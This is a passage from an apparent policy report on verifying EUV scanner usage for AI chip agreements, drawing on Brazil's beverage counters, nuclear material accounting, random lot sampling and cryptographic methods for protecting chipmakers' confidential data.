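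By April 2010, Sicobe covered 108 factories producing beer, soft drinks and bottled water. Federal tax revenue from the sector had risen by 20% in 2009, according to *Collection rises 20% in the beverage sector* (Rolli and Fernandes, 2010). The tax authority credited Sicobe with reducing evasion, while manufacturers said that higher sales also contributed. Without a comparison group of factories that had no counters, it is hard to say how much of the increase Sicobe caused.

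Producers paid R$0.03 for every bottle or can, and the cost caused trouble from the beginning. ETCO's *Beverage sector attacks inspection fee* (2009) describes how an association of Brazilian drinks makers went to court that year to stop the payments. The fee was the same for a cheap local soft drink as for an expensive beer, so it was hardest on small producers. Correio Braziliense (2025) puts Sicobe's maintenance costs at R$1.4 billion. This is probably an annual figure, since the fee would raise that much from about 47 billion containers, and Brazil was producing about 25 billion litres of beer and soft drinks a year.

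The mint had hired a subsidiary of SICPA, a Swiss maker of security inks, to run the scheme's counters. Brazilian police began investigating bribery over the contract in 2015, and in 2021 the subsidiary agreed to pay about R$760 million in a settlement with the government. A threat model for EUV should therefore include the verifier's staff and contractors, who could take bribes to overlook a discrepancy.

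Brazil's tax authority suspended the requirement to use Sicobe in 2016. inside.beer's *Brazil* (2025) attributes the suspension to high costs, technical flaws and limited efficiency. In 2020, someone complained to the federal audit court that the suspension had made inspections harder and was illegal because a 2015 law still required the counters. The court ordered the tax authority to bring Sicobe back. The government appealed to the Supreme Federal Court, arguing that restoring it would cost about R$1.8 billion a year, more than the tax authority's entire electronic system.

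Justice Cristiano Zanin blocked the audit court's order in April 2025. In October, he voted to make the block permanent in *Mandado de Segurança 40.235 Distrito Federal* (Zanin, 2025). In his view, the audit court had no power to force the tax authority to restart the system.

An EUV meter would cost far less than Brazil's counters did, relative to the value of the product. Suppose it cost $100 million a year for 314 scanners, each making 591,000 passes, as in Patel's estimate. That would be about $0.54 per pass, or $11 for a wafer with 20 EUV passes, which a foundry might sell for around $20,000. A legal dispute like Brazil's would be harder to avoid. Brazil's tax authority switched off its counters with an administrative order, and nine years later courts were still considering whether it had the power to do so. An agreement on EUV would have to specify who may suspend the meter and what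 happens to production while it is off.

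## Checking the records against independent measurements

A record that was false when the scanner wrote it can still pass signature and hash checks, but it is harder to sustain if it must also agree with quantities that other people measure. Printing a wafer uses silicon, resist, tin, electricity and scanner parts, and produces dies that someone packages and tests. A factory that hid 100,000 EUV passes would also have to hide these inputs and the resulting dies. Comparing records with such independent measurements is called reconciliation, and nuclear inspectors have relied on it for decades.

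### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Countries under nuclear safeguards must keep accounts of their nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains. Each plant records its opening stock, what it receives and what it sends out, and then measures what is left. The gap between the books and the measured stock is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula as

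MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the opening stock, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the closing stock. A plant that starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 left. If it finds only 517, its MUF is 3 kilograms.

For countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. For powders and liquids, inspectors expect a gap because no measurement is exact. Suppose each of the four quantities has a typical error of 1 kilogram and the errors are unrelated. The typical error in the MUF is then

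√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 kilograms.

Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss of 3 kilograms or more about one time in 15, so a gap of this size is weak evidence of theft.

A statistics manual from the IAEA (1982) separates random errors from systematic ones. A scale with random errors reads a little high on some days and a little low on others, so the errors partly cancel. A scale that always reads 1% low has a systematic error, so its total error grows with the amount weighed. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

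Accounting therefore works worst at the largest plants, and it does not find secret ones. Even so, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) describes the foundation of IAEA safeguards as the ability to verify that nothing has gone missing from declared plants.

### A balance for wafers

Wafers are countable, which makes them easier to account for than plutonium powder. Nobody appears to have published a balance for an EUV meter, but the nuclear formula needs only new terms:

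missing wafers = (wafers in production at the start + wafers started) − (scrap + shipments) − wafers in production at the end.

Suppose a factory begins a month with 30,000 wafers in production. It starts 10,200 more, scraps 200 and ships 10,000, so it should still have 30,000. If a count finds 29,975, a full lot of 25 is missing.

Inspectors could list all lots at one moment and check a random sample of them, since they could not stop the factory to count every wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors who knew a carrier's empty weight could detect a missing wafer by weighing the carrier without opening it.

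A second balance connects the wafers to the exposure log. The latest layer on each wafer in production shows how many EUV passes the wafer has had. Suppose the factory makes only one product, which needs 20 passes per wafer, and finds the missing lot in storage.

| Wafers | Number | Average passes so far | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| Scrapped | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
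| In production at the end | 30,000 | 10.2 | 306,000 |
| In production at the start | 30,000 | 10.0 | −300,000 |
| Passes made during the month | | | 207,600 |

Rework adds another 2,100 passes, so the scanners' logs should show 209,700 for these wafers. If they show only 190,000, someone has probably deleted records of passes. The averages have to be accurate, because an error of 0.1 in the closing average would change the total by 3,000 passes.

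A careful cheat would omit the hidden wafers from the records of both wafers started and wafers shipped, so the two would still balance. The verifier needs figures from outside the factory to find those wafers.

### What each EUV pass uses

The number of blank wafers is the most useful of these figures. Five companies supply most of the world's 300-millimetre wafers, and their delivery records would show how many each factory received. The verifier would have to subtract the wafers that the factory used for testing or for products without EUV layers. Factories often strip and reuse test wafers, which makes the subtraction harder.

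The light itself is another possible check. At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², a wafer with an area of about 707 square centimetres receives

0.030 × 707 ≈ 21 joules per pass.

The real amount is lower because the dark parts of the mask reflect little light. It also depends on the dose, so 2.1 million joules could come from 100,000 passes at 30 mJ/cm² or 50,000 at 60 mJ/cm². A factory could therefore hide half its passes by reporting twice the actual dose. Resist and wafer deliveries would expose this, because a higher dose does not require more of either.

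The scanner's source makes EUV light by firing a laser about 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin. A 22-second exposure could therefore take up to 1.1 million pulses. A pulse counter can be exact, but the number of pulses per pass changes with the dose and rises as the mirror that collects the light gets dirty.

Tin use is less informative because the droplets keep flowing while the scanner waits for wafers, so it mainly shows how long the source was on. If the droplets are about 27 micrometres across, the source would use roughly 13 grams an hour. Electricity use also mainly shows how long the source was on. If a scanner and its source draw about 1.2 megawatts, a pass takes 5.5 kilowatt-hours at the NXE:3800E's rated speed and 16 at Patel's 75 wafers an hour. Only about a millionth of that energy reaches the wafer as EUV light.

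The factory spreads perhaps one or two millilitres of liquid resist on each wafer before an EUV exposure. A few chemical companies supply EUV resists and could report their deliveries. The verifier would have to allow for spills, expired bottles and differences between recipes. Some factories may use dry resists, which need a different calculation.

The table gives rough estimates of how precisely one could infer the number of passes from each quantity. No published trial appears to have tested these quantities for this purpose.

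| Quantity | Who else has figures | Likely error in the number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Wafer suppliers | 2–5%, mainly from test wafers |
| Light pulses | ASML, if it receives the counter data | 5–10% |
| Resist | Chemical suppliers | About 10% |
| Electricity | Power company, or the verifier's own meter | 15–30% |
| Tin and source parts | ASML and its suppliers | 20–30% |
| Mask and pellicle wear | Pellicle suppliers and inspectors | Could be wrong several times over |
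| Dies packaged and tested | Packagers and test companies | 1–2% if they receive whole wafers, 5–10% if they receive only working dies |

Pellicles rank near the bottom because their reported lifetimes range from 5,000 to 50,000 wafers. Pellicle wear could still reveal a large lie about one mask. For example, inspectors would have good reason to question a registry entry of 2,000 exposures for a mask that had already worn out several pellicles.

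Nuclear inspectors already use physical measurements in this way. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a system that calculates a research reactor's heat output from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. The result can reveal whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear material. A verifier could similarly measure the heat in an EUV scanner's cooling water to check whether it had been running when it was supposedly idle.

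### How much a factory could hide

The factory owner described earlier makes 600,000 passes in a quarter but reports 500,000 to stay within a quota. If the factory prints nothing else, its resist use will be 20% higher than the report implies. With a typical error of 10%, an honest factory would show an excess that large about once in 44 quarters, so the excess would justify an inspection but not an accusation. If pulse counts have a typical error of 5%, the same 20% excess would be very hard to explain as chance.

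Now suppose that the factory makes 3 million passes a quarter and reports 2.9 million. The owner has hidden the same 100,000 passes, but the true total is only 3.4% more than reported, well within the error of most physical checks. At 20 passes per wafer, the hidden passes require 5,000 blank wafers, which suppliers can count exactly. In a large factory, the wafer balance is therefore much more likely to reveal the false report than the resist or electricity bill.

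Averaging three checks that each have a 10% error would reduce the error to about 6% if the errors were unrelated. The reduction would be smaller for pulses, tin and electricity, because all three depend on how long the source runs and a change in dose would shift them in the same direction.

The verifier could reduce systematic errors by watching each factory expose a few thousand wafers and measuring the resist and electricity used. It would repeat this calibration after major changes to the scanner or process. The IAEA maintains agreed target values for its measurement uncertainty. An EUV verifier could set similar values for resist and electricity measurements in advance, so that neither side could choose the margin of error after seeing the result.

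### Same totals, different products

Suppose a factory makes 600,000 passes for accelerators and 400,000 for phone processors, but reports 500,000 for each, so the total is still correct. If both products use the same process and dose, each pass uses the same amount of light, resist and electricity, so measuring these will not reveal the false labels.

Counting the finished dies might reveal false records. If the owner relabelled 5,000 accelerator wafers as phone wafers, the records would imply about 3 million more phone processors than the factory delivered, at roughly 600 per wafer. Packagers and phone makers could report that they never received them. The owner might claim that the wafers were defective, but would then have to show inspectors 5,000 scrapped wafers with phone processors on them.

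This comparison could take months, because the wafers have to leave the factory first. It is also less useful when the false label is for a product that resembles an accelerator, such as a gaming card with the same die. For wafers still in production, inspectors need to look at the patterns themselves.

### Checking lots at random

An inspector could choose a lot number at random, ask the factory to bring that lot, and compare a wafer from it with the registered mask. The size and arrangement of the dies would often distinguish a large accelerator from a phone processor. For a closer check, the inspector could image a small area of the wafer with an electron microscope and compare it with the registered layout or the mask's fingerprint, under rules that protected the design.

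If 5% of lots have a false product type, the chance that 60 randomly chosen lots include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%.

More generally, to find at least one false label with probability *P* when a fraction *f* of lots have one, inspectors need

*n* = log(1 − *P*) ÷ log(1 − *f*)

lots, rounded up.

| Share of lots with a false label | Lots needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
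|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of lots inspectors must check depends on the share with false records and hardly at all on the size of the factory. Small violations therefore take many more checks to find. Baker uses essentially the same formula for AI chips in data centres. If a violation needed only 10,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

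Inspectors can check fewer lots if they concentrate on the labels a cheat would choose. Under a limit on AI chips, nobody gains by calling a phone processor an accelerator. In the example above, 100,000 of the 500,000 passes reported for phones were really for accelerators. If each lot takes about the same number of passes, 20% of the lots labelled as phone processors are mislabelled, and checking 14 of those lots would probably be enough to find at least one.

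These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a false label. If inspectors recognise only 80% of them, checking 60 lots gives a 91% chance of finding the 5% violation, and they would need to check 74 to get back to 95%. A false label might also be a mistake, so finding one should lead to more sampling before anyone treats it as cheating.

The factory must not be able to predict which lots inspectors will choose, or to replace a wafer after they choose it. Baker recommends inspections at random times and on short notice. He also suggests making data centres hold AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that an operator can't always claim that the requested chip has just left. A factory could likewise hold finished wafers for two days and declare their product type at the start of that period, before it knows which lots inspectors want.

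The IAEA's glossary also describes systems that automatically compare an operator's declarations with the agency's own sensor data. If the two agree, the operator may go ahead with a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. For chips, a natural point for this check would be just before the packager cuts up the wafers, when inspectors can still see the whole pattern and count the dies.

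Inspectors could also sample finished chips at the packaging plant, trace each one to its lot and mask set, and strip it down layer by layer to compare its patterns with those on the masks. This destroys the chip, but it tests the whole chain of records from the mask to the product. It would also catch a designer that declared a die for one use and sold it for another, which an inspection of wafers might miss.

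### Finding unregistered scanners

A scanner missing from the register could print wafers without creating records for the verifier to check. At Patel's estimate of 591,000 passes a year, one such scanner could print about 29,500 wafers a year with 20 EUV passes each. With 60 very large dies on each wafer, that would be nearly 1.8 million accelerator dies a year before allowing for defects.

Baker considers two places where a country might hide chip-making machines. One is a factory it has already declared. Inspectors could search the site and check for secret rooms by comparing the building with its declared floor plan. They could also watch the gates for machine parts going in and undeclared chips coming out. Measuring power use would help them find a hidden EUV scanner only if they metered individual circuits, because an extra megawatt or so is easy to miss in a large factory's total.

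The other place is a secret factory, which Baker suggests looking for by watching for construction with satellites, monitoring what suppliers sell, and giving inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites. The nuclear record shows why supplier data and intelligence would matter. The IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker counts four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

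EUV scanners should be easier to trace than nuclear material, because ASML makes all the commercial ones. The verifier could add new deliveries to the opening number of scanners and check that each one was either in use or retired. It could then make a rough comparison with published figures. ASML (2025) recognised revenue on 44 EUV systems in 2024. In September 2026, TrendForce reported ten high-NA systems running at four customers, with three more on the way or being installed.

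Scanner counts would not match unless everyone counted at the same stage. ASML may record revenue from a scanner in a different year from its delivery, and some scanners never reach the buyer. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC bought an EUV scanner that remains in the Netherlands. Retired scanners also need regular checks, because someone could use their parts to repair or assemble another machine.

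ASML's deliveries of spare parts could provide further evidence. If a factory used enough source parts for ten busy scanners but had registered only eight scanners, the verifier would want to know where the extra parts had gone.

### The dispute over an EUV scanner in China

This kind of inventory was in dispute in June 2026, when Washington suspected that an EUV scanner had reached China. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that ASML denied any such shipment and argued that secretly moving and running a scanner would be close to impossible. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. The US Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about whether it had proof, and the United States had raised similar suspicions before without producing any. Liu (2026) writes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to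 tougher reality* that the rumour met with ridicule.

The public evidence favours ASML. But ASML's argument about servicing relies on the company's own knowledge of its machines, and US officials were questioning whether it was acting in good faith. An independent register could have settled most of the matter. Inspectors would have visited the 314 scanners in use and the 26 that customers had retired, and checked each serial number against ASML's production records. If they had found all 340 and the production records were complete, no ASML scanner could have been missing.

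That inventory would not cover a machine that ASML did not build. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing sources, that China had built a prototype EUV system. ASML would have no serial number or service history for such a machine, and no connection to it. Unless China declared it, a verifier would have to look for signs of production, such as purchases of EUV mask blanks and resist. Those purchases would reveal less if China also learned to make the materials itself.

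## What chipmakers would want kept secret, and ways to protect it

A verifier that did all these checks would know more about the advanced chip industry than any company in it. It could see how much each customer had ordered, which factories were having trouble and how each manufacturer ran its scanners. Chipmakers have refused government requests for much less information than this. But some have been willing to report totals by type of product, and a meter's published results need to include little more than that.

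### What each field could reveal

The sample registry entry and exposure record together have 24 fields. Some, such as a blank's serial number, mean little to outsiders, but others are valuable, especially in combination.

| Fields | What they could reveal | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mask set, owner and number of wafers | How much each customer orders | The customer's rivals, investors |
| Lot type and date | When a new product will launch | The customer's rivals, investors |
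| Revision | That a design had a fault, and how long the fix took | The customer's rivals, investors |
| Number of mask copies | The volume that the chipmaker expects | Rivals, investors |
| Wafers started, compared with shipments | Yield | Rival chipmakers, customers bargaining on price |
| Layer and exposure number | How many EUV layers a process has, and which need two masks | Rival chipmakers |
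| Recipe, dose and exposure time | The type of resist, and roughly what a layer costs to print | Rival chipmakers, resist suppliers |
| Scanner and exposure times | Breakdowns and spare capacity | Customers, rival chipmakers |
| Designs and areas | Die size, and which companies share a test mask | The designer's rivals |

An advanced wafer can take 14 to 20 weeks to fabricate (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021), so the records would show a new product months before its launch. If a mask set went from 200 engineering wafers in January to 15,000 production wafers in March, anyone who saw the records could reasonably guess that a large launch was coming in the autumn. Investors or the verifier's own staff could trade on that information.

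Yield is one of the figures chipmakers guard most closely. The Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* calls it a key indicator of a chipmaker's abilities. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 accelerator wafers with 60 dies each, and the designer receives 420,000 working dies. The yield is 70%, and at $20,000 a wafer each working die costs $476. If the designer learned that a rival foundry charged the same price per wafer but had a yield of 85%, or $392 per working die, it would ask for a discount. A foundry's bargaining position would also weaken if customers learned that it had spare capacity.

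Removing a data field does not always hide its value. A higher dose makes an exposure take longer, so a rival that knew the scanner model and the exposure time could estimate the dose. To hide the dose, the factory would have to report only the combined time for many layers.

A government could use a list of who orders from which factory to choose targets for sanctions or to find where a rival's supply is most vulnerable.

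### The 2021 supply-chain questionnaire

During the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies for some of the same information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) contained 26 questions, half for chip suppliers and half for buyers. Suppliers had to describe their processes, annual sales by end use, inventories, delivery times, spare capacity and plans to expand. For the products with the longest backlogs, they also had to name the top three customers and estimate each one's share of sales. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they gave a justification and supplied a public version.

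The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that contracts often require chipmakers to protect customers' identities, and that production levels are proprietary. It warned that disclosure could be "extremely damaging" and said Commerce had not explained how it would use the data.

Answering the US request for supply chain information was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to respond. TSMC said it would not hand over "confidential client information" (Caixin Global, *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs US Request for Supply Chain Information*, 2021), and its later reply contained no customer-specific data, according to The Japan Times (2021).

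Samsung left customer data and inventory volumes out of its submission and marked all of it confidential, Kim, Kim and Jung report in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*. It told Asia Economy that its contracts barred it from disclosing customer information and that it had consulted the US Commerce Department before leaving that information out. SK hynix based its public answer mainly on published market research. In a confidential document, it gave figures by industry, such as PCs and servers, without naming customers, according to Jeong in *SK Hynix Emphasizes Memory Supply Stability in the US*.

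A source told Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, that leaked inventories and prices would hurt memory makers more than foundries, because many devices use the same memory design. Buyers can therefore switch suppliers easily. An analyst added that giving Washington the names of Chinese customers would create geopolitical risks. In *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others*, Shen reports that industry watchers in China feared companies' answers to the US data request would help the United States target sanctions.

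Other companies gave even less detail. The Taiwanese packager ASE left most columns blank and attached a confidential data sheet, while the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor described its customers only by industry.

Commerce accepted much of this. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) praised the quality of more than 150 responses, though officials were still pursuing companies that had answered less fully. The published results gave medians, such as a fall in buyers' inventories from 40 days to less than 5, and listed the processes with the worst shortages, without identifying any company's figures.

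SK hynix's industry categories are close to the product types in a mask registry, so a company that objects to naming its customers could still report totals by product. The 2021 answers are weaker evidence that chipmakers would let anyone check those totals, because Commerce had no exposure records to compare the answers with.

### Applications for CHIPS Act money

In 2023, Commerce asked for more sensitive data, this time in return for subsidies under the CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. Applicants had to forecast the finances of their new factories. The requested data included wafer counts, operating rates, production volumes, yields, chip prices and materials, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023).

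Three Korean industry sources objected to giving the US government such figures and details of their costs. "Experts will be able to tell our strategy at a glance," one of them said (Lee and Blanchard, 2023, *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria*). South Korea's president raised the "excessive level of information provision" with the US trade representative. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could not accept some of the subsidy conditions, which also included sharing unexpected profits with the US government.

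KED Global reported that Commerce promised to protect confidential business information. Two weeks after the Korean complaints, officials also stressed that companies could use their own financial models and that the department's detailed spreadsheets were only examples. Gibson Dunn's *CHIPS Act Update* (2023) lists a few templates that were still required, mainly for the sources and uses of funds and the amount requested. The final application still had to be much more detailed than the first one.

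The full applications are not public, so it is hard to say how much the companies revealed. But they agreed on terms with the Commerce Department, which in late 2024 awarded up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, $4.7 billion to Samsung and $458 million to SK hynix. Chipmakers might also accept a meter more readily if it came with something they wanted, such as permission to keep making AI chips under an agreement that restricted those chips.

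### Samsung's workplace reports

Samsung has also fought the release of documents that have much less to do with production than a lithography exposure record does. South Korean employers must measure workers' exposure to hazardous substances and report the results every six months. In 2018, former workers at Samsung affiliates who had leukaemia or lymphoma, and their families, sought these reports to support compensation claims. The labour ministry agreed to release them, and Samsung challenged the decision.

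A trade ministry committee supported Samsung, finding that the process names, chemicals and quantities in the reports would let a reader infer national core technology, a legal category for South Korea's most important industrial knowledge. In May 2020, the Suwon High Court agreed that disclosure could harm Samsung. It found that the reports could reveal the factory's layout, capacity, output trends and degree of automation, according to Lee, in *Samsung Electronics Work Environment Report Is a Trade Secret*.

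In a separate case brought by Banolim, a group that campaigns for the health of semiconductor workers, an appeal court ordered the release of the process measured, the department or process name, and the work location. The Supreme Court upheld that order in April 2021, according to Choi's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*. The reported list of released items does not include the monthly quantities of chemicals. Judges in the two cases therefore disagreed about whether process names were secret. An agreement on EUV would need to settle in advance whether each data field is secret, or courts in different countries could also disagree.

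An earlier case suggests how to treat data that a company refuses to provide. Lower courts had rejected a claim by Lee Hee-jin, a former Samsung display worker with multiple sclerosis, partly for lack of workplace records, which Samsung and the labour ministry had withheld as trade secrets. Claims Journal (2017) reported that the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in 2017 that her work had caused the disease. The rule suggested earlier, which counts time missing from the records as accelerator production, could also apply to withheld records.

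### Secrecy laws and contracts

A chipmaker may not be free to share its process data even if it wants to. South Korea's industrial technology protection law, in force since 2007, requires companies to notify the government before they transfer national core technology abroad, or to get its approval if public money helped develop the technology. National core technology includes DRAM and foundry processes of 30 nanometres and below, which covers everything Samsung and SK hynix print with EUV. Since a 2019 amendment, public bodies generally may not disclose information about these technologies. Anyone who leaks such technology abroad can face at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (several million dollars).

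Taiwan added similar crimes to its National Security Act in 2022. Passing a "national core key technology" to a foreign power carries a sentence of 5 to 12 years. The official list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. In August 2025, prosecutors used the law to charge three people over the theft of secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

These laws protect technology, which is unlikely to include a quarterly total of accelerator passes but might well include a record of the layer, recipe and dose. Asking for approval every time a scanner exposed a lot would be unworkable, so Seoul and Taipei would have to pass laws giving the verifier standing permission. Each government could then limit what foreign inspectors see.

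Contracts are a smaller obstacle. Foundries and customers rarely publish their agreements, but confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, often after notice to the other party. Chipmakers could rely on this exception if governments made metering compulsory, though it probably did not cover answers to the 2021 questionnaire, which was voluntary.

### Remedies for each objection

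| Objection | Possible remedy | Maturity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals expose one customer's orders | Merge or withhold some totals | Routine in official statistics | Less detail |
| Recent data reveal launches | Publish late | Routine | Slower public reporting |
| Rivals or states could obtain layouts | Hashes that the company opens only on challenge | Widely used in software | Long-term storage of files |
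| Inspectors would see process settings | Managed access | Decades of use at nuclear sites | Slower, narrower inspections |
| Records would leave the factory | An auditor or sealed computer on site | Auditors are common, but the computer needs testing | Staff and security checks |
| One office would hold every rival's data | Secure computation of totals | Used in practice for simple sums | Small |
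| Even the totals are sensitive | Zero-knowledge proofs | Used daily in finance, but untested in chip factories | Engineering, and fewer cross-checks |

The simplest way to protect chipmakers' secrets is to publish late. The verifier could receive data every hour but publish nothing for a year, by which time most new products would be on sale. A delay of three months would be too short, because the wafers might still be in the factory.

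### When a total reveals one customer

Publishing only a combined total hides very little when one customer dominates. Suppose a foundry makes a million EUV passes in a quarter on its newest process: 800,000 for designer A, 150,000 for designer B and 50,000 for several small designers. If the verifier publishes the total, B can subtract its own passes and learn that A used at most 850,000, which is about 6% above the true figure.

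Statistical agencies have a test for this, called the *p*% rule. They withhold a total *T* if

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions. The left side is the part that the second-largest contributor can't account for. In the example it is 50,000. With *p* set to 10, the right side is 80,000, so the verifier should withhold the total.

It could instead combine the newest process with an older one. Suppose A and B each make 100,000 passes on the older process and other designers make 400,000. The combined total is 1.6 million, and A's share is 900,000. B now knows only that A used at most 1.35 million, which is 50% above the true figure. The combined figure passes the test, but readers can no longer see how much of the newest process went to each product.

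Withholding one process's total may not be enough to keep it secret. If the verifier published the foundry's overall total and the total for every other process, anyone could find the missing one by subtraction, so the verifier would have to withhold at least one more figure. It could also add random noise to the published figures and use the exact ones to enforce a quota.

### Pooling data from rivals

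Sharing data among competitors can also break competition law. Memory makers fixed DRAM prices around the turn of the century, and the US Justice Department later collected more than $700 million in fines. A meter that showed each company its rivals' output would let members of a cartel check whether any of them was secretly producing more than agreed.

The European Commission banned a data exchange of this kind in 1992. Tractor makers in the United Kingdom had been using vehicle registrations to see each other's sales in detail. Four companies held more than three-quarters of the market, and the Commission found that the exchange removed the uncertainty that made them compete. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998.

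US antitrust agencies used to offer a safe harbour for some exchanges of information between competitors in healthcare, which other industries also treated as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because they thought it too permissive. Statistics on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would fail even the old test, because only three companies make nearly all of it.

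When a government body collects data under a treaty, instead of companies swapping figures with each other, the danger is mainly in what the companies get back. The verifier could reduce it by giving each chipmaker only its own results and the public totals. A private auditor that worked for several chipmakers would need a separate team for each.

### Opening one piece of a layout

A company has to show inspectors the whole layout file to prove that it matches its hash in the registry. A Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that many software systems use, would let the company show only a small piece of the file.

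The mask shop would divide the layout into 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) tiles and hash each one. It would then hash the results in pairs, and repeat this until one hash remained, which would go in the registry. To prove what one tile contains, the company would show the tile and the 20 neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final one. Those 20 hashes take up only 640 bytes.

On a standard EUV field of 858 square millimetres, each tile would cover a square about 29 micrometres wide. Inspectors could choose a tile at random and photograph the same spot on a wafer with an electron microscope. A match would be good evidence that the factory used the registered pattern at that spot, and the check would reveal only a millionth of the design. If the factory had altered only a small area, inspectors would probably miss it.

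Each tile also needs a secret random number, because a rival could otherwise guess the contents of an empty or repetitive tile and check the guess against its hash. The same problem affects production data, such as the number of wafers in a lot. If that number were hashed alone, anyone could hash the numbers from 1 to 25 and see which one matched.

The US Copyright Office already accepts chip layouts with some layers withheld, but it has no way to check the missing parts later. A Merkle tree would let a verifier check them.

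### Managed access and auditors on site

Nuclear inspectors have long had to work without exposing industrial secrets. In the early 1980s, countries with gas centrifuge plants agreed on rules for inspecting the halls where the machines enrich uranium. Inspectors could enter at short notice to check that the plant had not been altered to make weapons material, but operators could restrict their route and what they saw. The IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol extended this idea, which it calls managed access, to commercially sensitive information at other sites. The operator may cover equipment or suggest another way to answer a question, as long as inspectors can still reach a conclusion.

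Staff at a chip factory could switch off the screens that show recipes, lead inspectors along a fixed route and let them read only the scanner's serial number and the mask's label. The factory should not be able to choose which scanner they inspect. If it refused to show them a scanner, inspectors could ask to see that scanner's sealed sensor instead, and treat a second refusal as a violation.

Auditors could also work permanently at each factory and send out only totals. Three auditors at each of 20 sites would cost $18 million a year, assuming $300,000 per auditor including expenses. They would need long confidentiality agreements and a ban on trading chip shares. Even so, they would still know the chipmakers' secrets when they moved to another job.

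A computer can do more of the work without that risk. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (2007) proposes a way to do this for software when a customer wants to check a supplier's source code but the supplier does not want to reveal it. The customer decides what a shared program checks, and the supplier controls everything the program sends out. The program then produces a cryptographic certificate that links the checked source code to the software the customer bought.

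To meter exposures, the verifier would supply a sealed computer that reads the exposure records inside the factory, and the factory would control the computer's only outgoing connection. A quarterly report with a seven-digit total for each of eight product types contains only about 23 bytes of information, so the factory's owner could read all of it before releasing it and be confident that it didn't contain a hidden layout file.

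Each side would still have to trust the computer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider a larger version of this problem, which is how to check the work of AI data centres. Part of their answer is a separate data centre that all sides inspect and that runs privacy-preserving computations. They think such verification could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. An EUV meter would need far less computing power, perhaps a single rack, but governments would have to inspect its computers just as carefully.

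### Adding up secret numbers

Secure computation lets companies calculate a total without revealing their own figures. Suppose three memory makers used 400, 250 and 150 thousand EUV passes for HBM. Each company splits its number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three computers, each run by a different government. In this example, everyone keeps only the last three digits of any sum.

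| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 713 | 58 | 629 | 400 |
| Company B | 305 | 842 | 103 | 250 |
| Company C | 96 | 471 | 583 | 150 |
| Total | 114 | 371 | 315 | 800 |

Each computer adds the shares it receives and publishes the result. Together the three results give 800, the correct total. Even if two operators pooled their shares, they would learn nothing about any company's figure beyond what the total reveals, because the third share could be any number.

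Secure computation is fast for sums and has been practical for years. In 2008, Danish sugar-beet farmers used it to find a market price for production contracts without revealing their bids. Employers in Boston later used it to measure pay gaps without sharing salaries. More complicated calculations take much longer, but metering mostly requires addition.

Secure computation does not solve the problem of dominant companies, because Company A can still subtract its 400 from the total and learn that its rivals made 400 between them. It also does not stop a company from entering a false number. Preventing that requires taking the inputs from signed scanner records.

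### Proving a total without opening the records

A cryptographic commitment could link those signed records to a secret total. The company can't change the committed number, and nobody else can read it. Some commitments can also be added together without revealing the numbers they contain.

In a toy version, the commitment to a number *m* is the remainder when 2<sup>*m*</sup> × 3<sup>*r*</sup> is divided by 23, where *r* is a random number. For a lot of 3 wafers with *r* = 4, the commitment is 4. For a lot of 5 wafers with *r* = 2, it is 12. The verifier multiplies the two commitments to get 48, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23.

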